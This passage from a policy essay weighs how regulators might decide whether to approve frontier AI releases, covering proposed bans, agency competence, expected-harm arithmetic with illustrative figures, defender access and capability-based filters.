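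Some politicians think the possibility of irreversible harm rules out approval altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A ban would still need a criterion, since someone would have to decide which models humans can control and on what evidence.

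Critics can fairly complain that several of the inputs here are invented. Nobody knows how many groups would try to misuse a model or how much it would help them, and officials might mistake the figures for measurements. But people who call a risk "acceptable" are also judging its probability, without showing that judgment. With rough numbers, a critic can say that ten groups are more realistic than one and show that the testing must then be ten times as extensive. The numbers are good enough for comparing assumptions and adding up risk across releases, but too rough to separate a model with a risk of one in 9,000 from one with a risk of one in 11,000, so the agency should not let a decision depend on such a difference.

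Giving the decision to an agency would stop developers from judging themselves, but the agency may not be competent to judge them. Most of the expertise and computing power is inside the companies, and an agency that depends on their goodwill may hesitate to refuse a deployment. It might also be given the job of promoting the industry, as the AEC was. But the NRC and Finland's STUK show that a government can build up technical staff and let them delay expensive projects. An agency for AI would need comparable powers and salaries that compete with the developers'. Until one exists, licensed third parties could do the testing, provided the developer cannot choose or dismiss them.

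### The case for lighter criteria

Every criterion that prevents releases also delays benefits. Suppose that a stricter review holds up a model for 60 days and cuts its chance of causing a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the review prevents

10,000 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 9 expected deaths

If the model would save 100 more lives a year than the model already in use, about 16 more people die because of the delay. On these made-up figures, the review does more harm than good. But if the disaster would kill a million people, the review prevents 900 expected deaths and is clearly worthwhile. Much of the disagreement about strict rules is therefore about how bad the worst case could be and how much a new model improves on what people already have.

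Delaying deployment can also weaken defences. OpenAI cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities spread. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but not for releasing the same abilities to everyone, and OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group. On the same page, OpenAI says that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress.

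Another argument is that developers learn from use what they could not learn beforehand. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that advances through repeated deployment as well as theory. Use reveals common faults, unexpected kinds of misuse and near misses. But developers will probably learn nothing from use about an event with a chance of one in 10,000 a year until it happens, and a release can cause the harm they hoped to learn to prevent. Learning from use is a better reason for releasing a model gradually than for releasing it with less evidence.

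The rules may also need room to change. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that companies should adopt risk practices early, even if they are poorly justified at first, and revise them often. It suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the important open questions. A detailed law written in 2024 would have missed much of what developers learned in the next two years. But this flexibility also lets a company weaken its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A regulator could allow developers to tighten their rules immediately but require public notice, with reasons, before they loosen them.

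The strict criterion makes most sense for the few models that add something dangerous to what people can already do. An initial filter based on computing power, perplexity or quick capability tests could let developers release the rest after notifying the agency. The filter would sometimes be wrong, since a modest model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to better tools. The agency would need the power to recall a model for full review after release. It could use that power only while the developer still controlled access to the model.
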